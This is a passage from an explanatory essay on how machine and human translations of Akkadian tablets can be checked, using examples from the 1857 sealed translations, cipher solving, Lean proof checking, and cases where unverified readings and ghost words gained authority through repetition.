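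Suppose that one specialist finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. The second specialist found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If that specialist finds errors at the same rate everywhere, then 24 is 60% of the total, and the total is 40. In general,

estimated total = (first count × second count) ÷ errors in common

The estimated total number of errors is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together the two found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors, so an estimated 4 remain unfound. The estimate is rough because the counts are small, and a total of about 45 would not be surprising.

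The estimate assumes that both lists contain only real errors, which may not hold because specialists sometimes reject what the scribe actually wrote. If 6 of the 12 errors that only the first specialist reported were correct translations, the estimated total drops to 24 × 24 ÷ 18 = 32, including 2 that neither specialist found.

The method also assumes that the specialists' misses are independent. That assumption fails if both start from the same draft and it makes the same wrong readings look right to them. They will tend to catch the same obvious errors and miss the same fluent ones. Suppose the translation contains 50 errors. Independent specialists who found 30 and 24 of them would have about 14 in common. If shared blind spots raise the overlap to 18, the specialists will have found 36 different errors between them, and the formula will estimate a total of 40. They will believe that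 4 errors remain when there are 14. Correlated errors are a problem here, as they are with panels of machine judges, and the less independent the specialists are, the more reassuring the result looks.

Two specialists can reduce the problem if one translates the text before seeing the draft, or if each works from a different system's draft. They should also publish their separate lists, which the Galen team did not do, so that others can calculate the overlap. Even without a draft, two people with the same teachers and dictionaries will share some blind spots.

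Many tablets have only one available specialist, so there is no second list of errors to compare. A second reading by the same person is a poor substitute, because someone who misunderstood a rare word the first time will probably misunderstand it again. Planted errors, like those Sarti and colleagues used, can partly make up for this. If a specialist catches 10 of 13 planted errors and also finds 30 real ones, the catch rate of 77% implies about 39 real errors in all. But this estimate holds only if the real errors are as easy to see as the planted ones, and the person who plants them has to know enough Akkadian to make them convincing.

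## What can confirm a reading when there is no second specialist to ask?

Some readings come with evidence that people can test with only one specialist, or none. The judges in Assyriology's most famous test did not need to know Akkadian.

### The sealed translations of 1857

In the 1850s many people doubted that anyone could read Assyrian. Edward Hincks and Henry Rawlinson, who had done much of the decipherment, held that one sign could stand for several syllables. Sceptics replied that such a script would let a translator find almost any meaning in a text.

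In March 1857 William Henry Fox Talbot sent the Royal Asiatic Society in London a sealed translation of an inscription of King Tiglath-Pileser I. Rawlinson was about to publish his own version. Talbot argued that agreement between translators who had not communicated would be much better evidence than later endorsements of Rawlinson's version, which doubters would attribute to his authority.

The Society asked Rawlinson, Hincks and Jules Oppert for sealed versions too. A committee opened the packets in May and only had to compare the English translations with one another. It published its findings with the translations in *Comparative Translations* by Talbot, Hincks and colleagues. Rawlinson translated the whole inscription and Talbot most of it. Hincks had time for 28 of the 54 paragraphs, and Oppert translated 21 from an inferior copy.

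The versions agreed on the general sense of nearly every paragraph, and where they differed widely, the translators had often marked the passage as doubtful. Torres Torres recounts that the Society officially accepted the decipherment on 29 May 1857.

The judges were somewhat generous. Horace Wilson, the Society's president, wrote that three of the translators had spelled most of a list of 39 countries identically, and that at most three names really differed. In the printed list, only six names are spelled identically in all three versions. Most of the others differ slightly, like "Sherabili", "Sharabili" and "Shirabili", but about half a dozen are further apart, such as "Likhanuhi", "Tarkanabi" and "Nukhanabat". Even so, random guesses would not have matched nearly so closely.

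The translators did worse on the meanings of individual words. Where the king boasts of his hunting, Rawlinson wrote that he killed ten wild buffaloes and captured four. Hincks wrote that he killed four elephants and captured four, while Talbot left the animal's name, *amsi*, untranslated. In modern editions the king kills ten elephants and captures four, so Hincks was right about the animal and Rawlinson about the number killed. Where Rawlinson wrote of 300 fugitive "heretics", Hincks wrote of female slaves. One god appeared as Vul, Yem and Iv in different versions, and Assyriologists now call him Adad.

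Wilson also noticed that the translators were not fully independent. Talbot and Oppert had adopted sign values that Rawlinson and Hincks had proposed, which explained part of the agreement on names. If Rawlinson had given a sign the wrong value, the others could have repeated his mistake.

The test was therefore good evidence that the sign values and much of the vocabulary were right, since four people using a badly wrong system would have been unlikely to arrive at the same campaigns, temples and curses. It did not show that any particular sentence was translated correctly. Repeating the test with three language models would prove less, because the models have probably learned from many of the same editions and translations.

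### Checks that the tablets supply

Scribes often made several copies of royal inscriptions, omens and literary works. The inscription translated in 1857 survives on an eight-sided clay prism and on other fragments, according to an online reprint of Rawlinson's *Inscription of Tiglath Pileser I* (2000). Where one copy is broken, another may preserve the missing signs, so an editor doesn't have to guess. A second copy may also spell out in syllables a word that the first writes with a logogram, which shows how to read the logogram. But duplicates give little evidence of what a word means. More copies with *amsi*, for example, would not have settled whether the king hunted buffaloes or elephants.

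Bilingual texts provide evidence about meaning. The Persian king Darius I had the same proclamation carved in Old Persian, Elamite and Babylonian on a cliff at Behistun, in Iran, and Rawlinson used the Persian version to work out the Babylonian one. Scribes also added Akkadian translations to many Sumerian hymns and incantations. These translations are less reliable than they look, because many of the translators lived centuries after people had stopped speaking Sumerian.

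Accounts often end with a total, which readers can use to check the numbers. In cuneiform, a single upright wedge can mean 1 or 60. Suppose the entries in a list of rations are one wedge, 20 and 15. If the total is 36, the wedge means 1, and if the total is 95, it means 60. Sums can even help identify a word in an undeciphered script. Scholars agree that a word they transcribe as *ku-ro* in Linear A, a script of Bronze Age Crete, means "total", because on several tablets the number after it is the sum of the numbers before it.

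A correct sum doesn't confirm what the scribe was counting. If a machine translated the word for lead as "tin" throughout an account, the total would still be right. Scribes also made arithmetic mistakes, so a wrong total doesn't prove that the reader misread a number.

A fragment that physically joins a broken tablet can test a restoration of the missing text. The broken edges have to fit, and the half-signs on either side have to form whole signs, so people can verify the join without settling what the text means. When the missing piece of a letter from Mari was found, it largely confirmed Charpin's restoration, apart from one name. This was a fair test because he had published the restoration ten years earlier.

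Researchers can imitate such finds by hiding signs that survive, as the developers of gap-filling models do, and comparing the proposed restorations with the hidden signs. This gives an answer at once, but it can't show whether a particular restoration of a real gap is right.

Many texts have none of these checks. A private letter usually exists in one copy and one language, and has no total to check figures against. Some contracts came in clay envelopes that repeated their terms, but many envelopes are lost. Nobody seems to have counted how many tablets have at least one check. Royal inscriptions and literary works have the most, but specialists have already studied these closely. Checks are less likely to exist for an unpublished merchant's letter, where a machine translation is more likely to need them.

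### Why a long cipher solution is almost surely right

Historical ciphers also attract few experts, yet amateurs using AI solved dozens of them in 2026. Carter Church, an engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a coded French military letter of 1809, which Napoleon's stepson Eugène had sent on the emperor's orders to Marshal Marmont on the Adriatic. The model transcribed the signs and broke the code in six hours, using one blurry scan from a 1969 army journal, according to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026).

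Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period to find the solution, according to The Straits Times' *AI cracks centuries-old ciphers in historical archives* (2026). He asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the result. Tomokiyo said that AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September.

One hobbyist's approval would be weak support for a translation from Akkadian, but a cipher solution depends much less on such approval. Church told Live Science that his solution was "mechanically testable" (*AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*). Anyone can apply the key to the signs and check whether the result is French, and a wrong key would almost certainly produce nonsense.

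Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1949 how to calculate how long an enciphered text must be before its solution can be trusted. In simple substitution, each letter of the alphabet is always replaced by the same letter, so there are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Identifying the right one takes log₂(26!) = 88.4 bits of information.

The message has to supply enough information to rule out the wrong keys. A random letter carries log₂(26) = 4.7 bits, but letters in English are so predictable that each carries only about 1.5. The difference of 3.2 bits is the redundancy of English. It means that a random string of n letters has a chance of about 2^(−3.2n) of making sense. The expected number of wrong keys that would still give a sensible message is therefore

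2^(88.4 − 3.2n)

This number falls to about 1 when n = 88.4 ÷ 3.2, or roughly 28 letters. Shannon called this length the unicity distance.

| Length of message | Expected number of wrong keys that give sensible English |
|---|---|
| 20 letters | 22 million |
| 28 letters | 0.4 |
| 40 letters | 0.000000000001 |

If a message has only 20 letters, a solution's fluency is almost no evidence that it is correct, because millions of other solutions are just as fluent. At 40 letters, a fluent solution is almost certainly correct. The calculation is approximate because it treats all sensible English messages as equally likely, but confidence rises so steeply with length that the approximation hardly matters.

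The 1809 letter mixes symbols, numbers and letters, so its key must be larger. If the key took ten times as many bits, and French is about as redundant as English, the unicity distance would be about 280 letters. The letter has two dozen lines, so it is probably much longer than that.

Short coded messages need outside evidence. A French ambassador's letter of 1574 contains a coded paragraph that may have been too short to solve by analysis. Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026) reports that Sergey Ryabov recovered the cipher from another of the ambassador's letters, where someone had written the decipherment in the margin, in effect making it a bilingual text. Outside evidence can also support a solution that already looks good. Languagehat's *Perwich Letter Deciphered* reports that two people independently solved a coded letter of 1670, and that its contents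 matched gossip the Venetian ambassador had reported the same day.

### When a solver has too much freedom

Shannon's formula counts every choice the solver can make, including the choice of rule. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved a cipher by the 17th-century Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) explains that the cipher has two lines of 32 numbers, which follow 32 numbered paragraphs in Urquhart's book. The first number in each line picks out a word in the first paragraph, the second number a word in the second, and so on. The initials of these words spell a rhyming prayer for Charles II.

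This rule leaves almost nothing to adjust, except that one Latin phrase has to count as a single word. Sixty-four letters have about 205 bits of redundancy, and trying a billion different rules would add only 30 bits of freedom. Even with that many tries, the model would have had practically no chance of finding a prayer by accident.

Fable then applied the same idea to a longer cipher by Urquhart, using pages instead of paragraphs, but the result is less tidy. Of 275 readable letters, 231 come from the right word and the other 44 from a word one to three places away. Nine more letters make no sense, and from the 159th number onward the page count is off by one. In the comments on Schneier on Security's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026), readers disputed whether the solution fits the printed book. One commenter reported that the University of Glasgow's copy has no missing or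 repeated page that would explain the shift.

A rough calculation still favours the solution. Choosing which 44 letters to adjust, and by how much, gives the solver about 290 bits of freedom, less than the 880 bits of redundancy in 275 letters. This depends on Jaff's counts being right, but anyone with a copy of the 1652 edition can repeat them.

A 2025 case shows how a fluent solution can fail. In May of that year, AFIO's *We Have a Winner in the Armstrong-Madison Encrypted Letter Contest* (2025) announced that a member of the association, which represents former US intelligence officers, had decoded an 1808 letter from the American diplomat John Armstrong. The announcement doesn't mention AI. It gave the decoded text, a complaint about French treatment of American shipping, and listed reasons to trust it, among them good grammar, coherence and a style typical of the period. Five months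 later, Tomokiyo wrote in Cryptiana's *Decoding Armstrong's Letter* (2025) that the letter "remains to be solved", and the editor of Madison's papers was asking codebreakers for help.

In this type of code each number stands for a word, so every new number gives the solver another free choice. The decoded text has 60 words and the published table has 56 numbers, so few numbers had to make sense in more than one place, and almost any complaint of about the same length would have fitted equally well. The table also doesn't match the text very well. It has three numbers for "have" and three for "to", though each word occurs only twice. It has none for "seamen", "examined" or "receive", and none for the "not" in the statement that American ships must not enter French ports.

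Kryptos, a sculpture at CIA headquarters whose last section is still unsolved, has attracted many more solutions of this kind. By March 2025 its creator, Jim Sanborn, was receiving many wrong answers from people who had used chatbots and were completely convinced by them, according to Boing Boing's *CIA Kryptos sculptor disgusted by flood of wrong AI solutions* (2025). Solvers who can invent both the method and the key have far more freedom than the formula for simple substitution allows.

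### What a computer can check in a proof

Mathematics has a stricter check. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a version of the proof that a computer has checked in full. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days.

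The code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check each step. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel, the small core program that does the checking, verified every logical step. The proof fails if any step doesn't follow, regardless of who wrote it or how convincing it looks.

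The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that a claim in Walter's 1986 proof of the theorem was false, and that the team worked with two specialists, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to fill the gap. Expert readers had let the faulty argument stand for 40 years before a mechanical check found the error. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) notes that the theorem itself is true.

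People still have to judge whether a theorem written in Lean means what mathematicians intend. If someone defined "simple group" so narrowly that hardly any groups qualified, Lean would accept an easy but worthless proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Writing a theorem in Lean is itself a translation, and Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, cannot check whether that translation is faithful.

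People also need to check the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, Van Doorn (2019) wrote out the classification of finite simple groups in an earlier version of Lean, using an axiom that let him leave out the proof of any statement. That was reasonable because the project was meant only to state theorems, but in a project that claimed to prove them, the same axiom would let someone "prove" that 1 equals 2.

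These tasks are much smaller than checking the proof, because a mathematician has to read only the final statement, the definitions it depends on and a short list of axioms, not the millions of lines that connect them. Other formal work can help with the definitions. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs many of the groups on the list and proves how different constructions of them are related, but does not prove that the list is complete.

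### Why fluent English proves so little

No program can check a translation the way Lean's kernel checks a proof, because nobody has written rules that decide whether an English sentence means the same as an Akkadian one. Fluent English is also weaker evidence for a translation than readable text is for the solution to a cipher. A wrong cipher key usually produces gibberish, but a translation model can produce fluent English even when it has misread the source.

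Fluency is evidence for a reading only to the extent that a wrong reading would lack it. A wrong cipher key almost never turns a long message into good English. The key is fixed and cannot add meaning, so if it produces a sensible letter, the sense must have been in the message. A language model is trained to write sensible English, so its wrong translations are very often fluent too. For example, the line about the king and the temple was just as fluent after the machine dropped the "not".

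Something like Shannon's argument does apply to Akkadian as a whole. The same sign values and vocabulary have to work across hundreds of thousands of tablets, far more text than a false decipherment could make sense of. Talbot and colleagues record that in 1857 one of the judges, the Egyptologist Gardner Wilkinson, was already reassured to find that the translators gave a disputed word the same meaning wherever it occurred. But this certainty doesn't extend to each sentence. Nobody doubts that *an-na-ku* can mean either "I" or "lead". A reader deciding which one a scribe meant in a particular line has only that line and whatever survives around it, and sometimes both meanings fit.

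## How do unchecked readings become accepted facts?

A wrong translation can become an accepted fact without anyone acting dishonestly. Suppose a website translates the line about the king and the temple, drops the "not", and marks the result as a machine draft. A student collecting royal rituals copies the sentence into a spreadsheet, with the tablet's number as the source. A historian of religion who doesn't read Akkadian uses the spreadsheet to count royal visits to temples. A textbook cites the historian, and a later article cites both. The claim now has two references and a tablet number, and readers can't tell from the article that it came from a machine translation.

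People lose the warning because they copy sentences more often than the notes attached to them. If each of four people in such a chain keeps the warning 80% of the time (an invented figure), it survives in 0.8⁴, or 41%, of chains. Scholars were losing warnings this way long before machine translation. Some of the best-documented examples come from Greek inscriptions, where the warning is a pair of square brackets.

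### Restorations used as evidence

Editors of inscriptions put square brackets around restorations and a dot under a letter when traces survive but the reading isn't certain. The University of Waterloo's *Greek Epigraphy* lists these and similar signs for students. In *History from "Square Brackets"* (1989), the historian Ernst Badian attacked scholars who treat bracketed words as evidence. He restated the argument in *Alexander and Philippi* (1993).

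Badian's example was a broken inscription from Philippi, in northern Greece, which records decisions by Alexander the Great about disputed land. Some historians believed that official documents called the rulers of Macedon *basileus* ("king") even before about 331 BCE. Editors who shared this belief filled a gap before Alexander's name with the words "to King". N. G. L. Hammond called the restoration "almost certain" and used it to show that Alexander had the title early in his reign. The inscription seemed to confirm the theory only because editors had relied on the theory to fill the gap. Badian compared this to a conjuror forcing a card on someone. He argued that all the evidence for the theory came from bracketed restorations or wishful thinking, though he did not say that the theory was false.

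Badian also found Hammond treating a guess as fact within a single page. Hammond first wrote that there "may have been" other matters on which Alexander had put off a decision, then wrote further down the page that envoys were bringing back his decisions on them. Hammond had also dated the ruling "confidently" to the winter of 335–334 BCE. Two years later he redated it to the campaign before that winter, apparently with the same confidence.

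The argument had little effect on later editions. Bettermann (2025), in *Der König kehrt zurück?*, re-examined the inscription 36 years after Badian's first article and found that every editor had put "king" in the gap. One of them, Miltiades Hatzopoulos, had also restored the opening line to read "As the envoys wrote from Persis", the Persian heartland. He dated the text to 330 BCE and took it as proof that Alexander considered the war over after capturing Persepolis and meant to return to Greece, a plan that no other source records.

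Only 4 of the 34 Greek letters in that restored line survive, and Hatzopoulos's own text marks all four as uncertain. The last doesn't match the shape of the same letter elsewhere in the inscription, and part of the first may be damage to the stone. Four of the inscription's nine fragments have been missing since the Second World War, so Bettermann relied partly on paper impressions of the stone and on notes from 1938. Badian had suggested "Persis", but only as one possibility among others, to show that nobody could be certain. Few historians of Alexander have used the inscription, so this restoration has probably done little harm.

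Other restorations have passed through a longer chain of scholars. An Athenian stone of the late fifth century BCE preserves part of Draco's law on homicide. In 1867 Ulrich Köhler filled one gap with words that imply a rule about self-defence, and gave no argument for them. Ronald Stroud based much of his 1968 edition on Köhler's restorations. Michael Gagarin accepted Stroud's text without question, so someone who relies on Gagarin is three steps away from the stone.

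Dots can also disappear. In a study of an inscription that scholars used to reconstruct a list of Athenian generals, H. T. Wade-Gery printed one letter first with a dot and later without it. He didn't mention that two earlier editions had read the stone differently. Later editors put the letter in brackets to show that they could not see it, but they kept the word he had restored around it.

Digital editions can preserve these warnings better than print. EpiDoc's *Editorial restoration*, part of a standard for encoding inscriptions, tells editors to tag restored text as "supplied" and lets them mark their certainty as low. Software then displays the tag as brackets on the screen. But a program that extracts only the words will drop the tag, so a conjecture will look the same as text that survives on the stone.

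A printed edition can become the one people trust even if it doesn't mark borrowed lines. *West's Iliad*, a review of Martin West's edition of Homer, remarks that everyone trusts the Oxford text of the *Iliad*, although it prints dozens of lines borrowed from similar passages without bracketing them. In Antigone's *The Science of Blunders* (2026), a textual critic makes fun of readers who accept Oxford's texts "as coming from heaven above".

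### Ghost words and a hero with the wrong name

A ghost word is a word that exists only because someone made a mistake. The English philologist Walter Skeat introduced the term in 1886. One of the longest-lived examples is *abacot*. Accounts of the Wars of the Roses mention a cap of Henry VI's, "a bycoket", decorated with two crowns. Chroniclers in the 16th century ran the two words together and garbled them into "abacot". Henry Spelman put the word in his glossary in the following century. Later dictionaries copied it, defining it as a cap of state in the form of a double crown that English kings used to wear, although the accounts had described only Henry's cap. James Murray, the first editor of the *Oxford English Dictionary*, exposed the mistake in 1882, after about three centuries.

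A dictionary with a large professional staff can also print a word that doesn't exist. In 1934 *Webster's New International Dictionary* included "dord", supposedly a term for density in physics and chemistry. An editor had written "D or d" on a slip of paper, meaning that either letter could abbreviate "density", and the staff had filed it as a word. Another editor noticed in 1939 that "dord" had no etymology.

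In December 1872 the Assyriologist George Smith announced that he had found a Babylonian account of the Flood. It belonged to an epic, and he read the hero's name as Izdubar by giving the signs some of their common syllabic values. Smith said the reading was provisional, but the name spread. In 1884 Leonidas Le Cenci Hamilton published an English verse version called *Ishtar and Izdubar*. Smith and others also identified the hero with Nimrod, the hunter in Genesis, so a provisional reading helped to support a link between the tablets and the Bible.

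In 1890 Theophilus Pinches published a tablet on which a scribe had spelled out the hero's name in syllables, showing that Izdubar should be read as Gilgamesh. The correction had taken 18 years, even though the epic was the most celebrated text in the field and specialists were eager to study it. Alfred Jeremias's book about the epic, published the next year, still used the old name in its title, *Izdubar-Nimrod*.

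A mistranslated word can mislead historians more than a wrong name can. Many early editors of the Old Assyrian merchants' letters translated *annaku*, one of the main goods that the merchants took to Anatolia, as "lead". In 1965, after scholars had been publishing the letters for decades, Benno Landsberger argued that it meant tin, and most Assyriologists now translate it that way in these letters. The difference matters to economic historians because Anatolian smiths needed tin to make bronze. "Lead" still appears in some translations, including the human one used to test the 2023 network.

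### How one claim gained 220,553 lines of support

Readers who can't check a claim often judge it by how many other works repeat it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, measured how misleading that can be. He studied the claim that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres abnormally produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. He collected all 242 English-language papers on the subject in PubMed, an index of medical research. 675 citations connected them.

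Four papers whose data supported the claim, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the citations to experimental evidence on it. The other 6% went to six papers whose data weakened or contradicted it. Three of those six examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. Nobody published a rebuttal of the six papers, but other authors rarely cited them.

Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. Paths multiply much faster than citations. Suppose that four review articles cite one experiment. Ten papers then cite all four reviews, and ten more papers cite all of those ten. The number of paths that lead back to the experiment is

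4 + (10 × 4) + (10 × 10 × 4) = 444

These 444 paths come from 144 citations and one set of data. In the real network, the number of paths supporting the claim grew 777-fold between 1996 and 2007, to 220,553, while 28 paths supported the critical view. One review article, which reported no data of its own, lay on 63% of all the paths.

Authors also stated some claims with more certainty as they repeated them. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper stated that the deposits come before other damage, and cited the first paper for this. Of the 37 citations supporting this point in the literature, nine led to papers that said nothing about the order of events, which Greenberg calls dead-end citations. Another study had found no trace of the protein or its precursor in three of five patients, but three papers cited it as confirmation.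 Ten years later, those three citations had grown into 7,848 paths, or chains of citations.

The study measured belief and did not test whether the claim was true. Greenberg also had to judge what each statement meant, and a second researcher checked only 17% of the material. Even so, the neglect of the six critical papers is too lopsided to be explained by how he sorted them.

The doctors who repeated the claim could have read the six papers, but a historian who doesn't know Akkadian can't check a translation against the tablet, so mistranslations should be harder to correct from outside the field. However, few tablets are cited hundreds of times, and one article by a specialist may be enough to overturn a reading that only three people have used.

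Some papers on machine translation of Akkadian already cite sources that don't support their claims. Wang cites the 2025 cuneiform competition as evidence about translation, and Jones and Mitkov use a Sumerian figure to introduce a study of Akkadian. Both mistakes concern publications in English, which any reader could have checked.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

A more recent error, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", spread partly through machines. No such technique exists, though scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique. Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on faulty research, found the phrase or a close variant in nearly two dozen articles.

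The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" probably has two origins, according to Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*. The first is a scanning error in two papers from the 1950s that were printed in two columns. The software that digitised them read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The second is a mistranslation from Farsi, in which the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019.

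The Farsi explanation fits these early papers better because they appeared before text-generating programs were widely used, and because most of the later articles also have authors from Iran. Either a typing error or a translation program could have produced the phrase.

The phrase became more common in the 2020s, and language models may have helped spread it. Snoswell and colleagues gave several models passages from the original papers to complete. Two early models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train models. These results show that authors could have picked up the phrase from a model, but they don't identify which authors did.

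A Russian chemist noticed it in November 2022 and left a comment on PubPeer, a forum where scientists criticise published papers. The publishers reacted very differently:

- Springer Nature retracted the chemist's example in 2024, citing a compromised review process and irrelevant references as well as odd wording.
- MDPI corrected another article so that it read "scanning electron microscopy".
- Elsevier at first defended a third article. The journal's editor-in-chief explained the phrase as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

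The editor had done what dictionary compilers did for *abacot* and found a meaning for a mistake.

Five years passed between the first known Iranian paper and the chemist's comment, even though the error was easy to detect. Anyone who knows microscopes can see that the phrase is wrong, and a text search finds every copy. The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that scans 130 million articles a week, now searches for it. Neither method would work on "the king goes down to the House of God", because the sentence makes sense and a search for it would also find correct translations of other tablets.

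### What is known about machine-translated tablets

The published tests of machine-translated Akkadian don't describe any case in which a scholar relied on a wrong machine translation. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the researchers compared the output with originals or human translations and did not track how readers later used it. Such a case would also be hard to recognise. An author who used a machine's draft may not mention it, and only a specialist who went back to the tablet would see the error.

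There is better evidence about the first step, when people who can't read Akkadian obtain the output. Anyone can install Wang's TabletCraft. Museum educators planning "write your name in cuneiform" displays wanted every image labelled "approximate, machine-generated". Wang adds that the Akkadian the program composes "should not be cited as primary historical evidence".

These warnings are sensible, but when someone copies a sentence out of the program, the label on the image isn't copied with it. The images can also lose their captions, leaving a picture of a clay tablet with a text that no scribe wrote. General chatbots offer even less protection. They usually display a notice that they can make mistakes, but the notice applies to everything they write and isn't included when a user copies an answer.

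Databases could spread errors further because scholars use them for reference. The translation project that CDLI announced in 2017 was to start with nearly 68,000 legal and administrative texts from the Ur III period, or 1.5 million lines. One aim was to give translations to scholars in related disciplines and to the public, who are least able to check them. The team also planned to store the new data permanently. The announcement doesn't explain how the database would distinguish a machine's translation from a specialist's, but it is short, and the project may have adopted a rule later.

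A useful label would show which program made the translation, when, and whether a specialist has checked it against the tablet or only against a transliteration. It is harder to decide where to put the label. A separate database field is easy to search, but people leave it behind when they copy the text. A mark inside the sentence is more likely to survive copying, as square brackets often do, but readers stop noticing it, a habit that David Sedley, a historian of ancient philosophy, called "bracket blindness". Using both would be safest, since a program can filter on the field and a person may still notice the mark. Labels would also help developers who collect translations as training data.

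It is well documented that machines make fluent errors in Akkadian, that developers offer the output to people who cannot detect these errors, and that unchecked claims in other fields can gain authority through repetition. It seems likely that the same will happen with machine-translated tablets if many people use these tools, but this is an inference. Nobody has measured how often machine translations enter published work or how many of those translations are wrong.

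### Do philologists catch the errors anyway?

Philologists can reply that they never treat an edition as final. They routinely re-edit texts, and sooner or later someone will check an important misreading against the original. The history of Gilgamesh's name and Bettermann's work on the Philippi inscription both support this reply.

Another example is the treaty between Athens and Egesta, a city in Sicily. According to Peter's Ancient History and Religion Pages, two scholars claimed in 1938 and 1940 that Athenian masons stopped carving the letter sigma with three strokes after 445 BCE. Historians then redated several inscriptions with the older sigma, including the treaty, from the 420s to the 450s. Harold Mattingly attacked the rule in 1961 and wrote of historians "imprisoned by a dogma". In 1990 Mortimer Chambers and colleagues examined the stone with enhanced photographs and a laser, and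 read part of the name of an official who served in 418/417. Most scholars now date the treaty to that year.

The system worked, but it took half a century, even for a treaty that historians of Athens cared about a great deal. Most cuneiform tablets get far less attention. Punia and colleagues counted 120,000 CDLI records with a transcription. Suppose 300 specialists each re-read ten of these texts a year, or 3,000 in all. If they spread their attention evenly, each text would be re-read every 40 years. If half of the re-readings went to the 2,000 best-known texts, those would be re-read every 16 months, and the other 118,000 every 79 years on average.

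Only the 120,000 is a real count, but attention is certainly uneven. An unpublished ration list may never get a second reader.

Specialists tend to go back to a text when a claim about it surprises them. If a machine translation said that an Assyrian king had sailed to Britain, someone would soon check the tablet, but a mistranslation that had him visiting a temple would surprise nobody. The errors most likely to survive are therefore those that agree with what historians already believe, and each one makes that belief look slightly better supported.

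A correction then has to reach the people who repeated the mistake. In Greenberg's network, even the researchers who published the critical findings hardly ever cited them again, perhaps because there was nothing more to say about a negative result. An online database is easier to correct than a printed book, since an editor can change a record once and every later visitor will see the correction. But it won't reach the student's spreadsheet, or the textbook that relied on that spreadsheet, unless somebody recorded where the sentence came from.

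## What happens when uncorrected translations train the next machine?

Developers who gather training text from the web can't check most of it, so they may pass a mistranslation on to the next machine. The leading teams in the Deep Past Challenge trained their models partly on text that language models had produced, but nobody seems to have traced an error in Akkadian from one machine to the next. There is more evidence from small living languages, because their speakers can read the web pages and spot the errors.

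There is strong evidence that many web pages in these languages are bad machine translations. The evidence that language models have learned from these pages is indirect, and the evidence that the models are worse as a result is weak.

### An encyclopedia without speakers

About 60,000 people speak Greenlandic, but people who did not speak it had written nearly all of the articles in the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). Kenneth Wehr, who had studied the language in Copenhagen, took over the edition in about 2021 and began by deleting almost everything.

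Wikipedia's Language Committee had already decided to close the Greenlandic edition when the magazine published its investigation on 25 September 2025. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) gives the committee's reasons, dated 12 September. Only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, and most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had pasted in text from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later from tools like Google Translate, and much of it was nonsense that could misrepresent the language. Only one active administrator was left to find and delete it. The committee allowed the remaining articles to move to the Incubator, a site for trial editions.

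Volunteers working on four African-language editions told MIT Technology Review that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The volunteers know those editions well, but they were estimating, not counting. The magazine also audited the edition in Inuktitut, a language related to Greenlandic and spoken in Arctic Canada, and estimated that more than two-thirds of the longer pages contained machine-translated passages. This doesn't mean that two-thirds of the edition's text is machine-translated, because the estimate leaves out the shortest pages and includes pages that are only partly machine-translated.

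The problem extends beyond Wikipedia. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied web content that exists in many languages. The poor quality of these versions suggested that machines had produced them, and they made up a large share of all web text in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train a machine on. Much of this content seems to have been poor in English before translation.

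### Scots, where nobody needed a machine

Software played little part in filling the Scots Wikipedia with bad text. In August 2020, people learned that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots, a close relative of English, had written nearly 23,000 of its articles. Press reports put this at about a third of the edition, but it had about 55,000 articles in 2018, so the share may have been closer to two-fifths. The articles were mostly English with Scottish-looking spellings, and ignored Scots grammar.

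Critics had mocked the edition's Scots since 2008, and one Wikipedia editor had proposed closing it, thinking it was a joke. Scots speakers did not seriously review the articles until after the publicity of 2020. They and other editors deleted most of the teenager's work, and the edition now has about 34,000 articles.

Plenty of people could have corrected the Scots and Greenlandic pages, but almost none of them were editing, so the number of people who read a language is only an upper limit on the number who will check it. Larger Wikipedia editions do better. After a group began paying translators to produce articles with the help of language models, a volunteer editor looked up a book that one draft cited for the history of a French noble family. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles* reports that the cited page didn't mention the family. The editor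 then checked a sample of the other translations.

### Have models learned from the bad pages?

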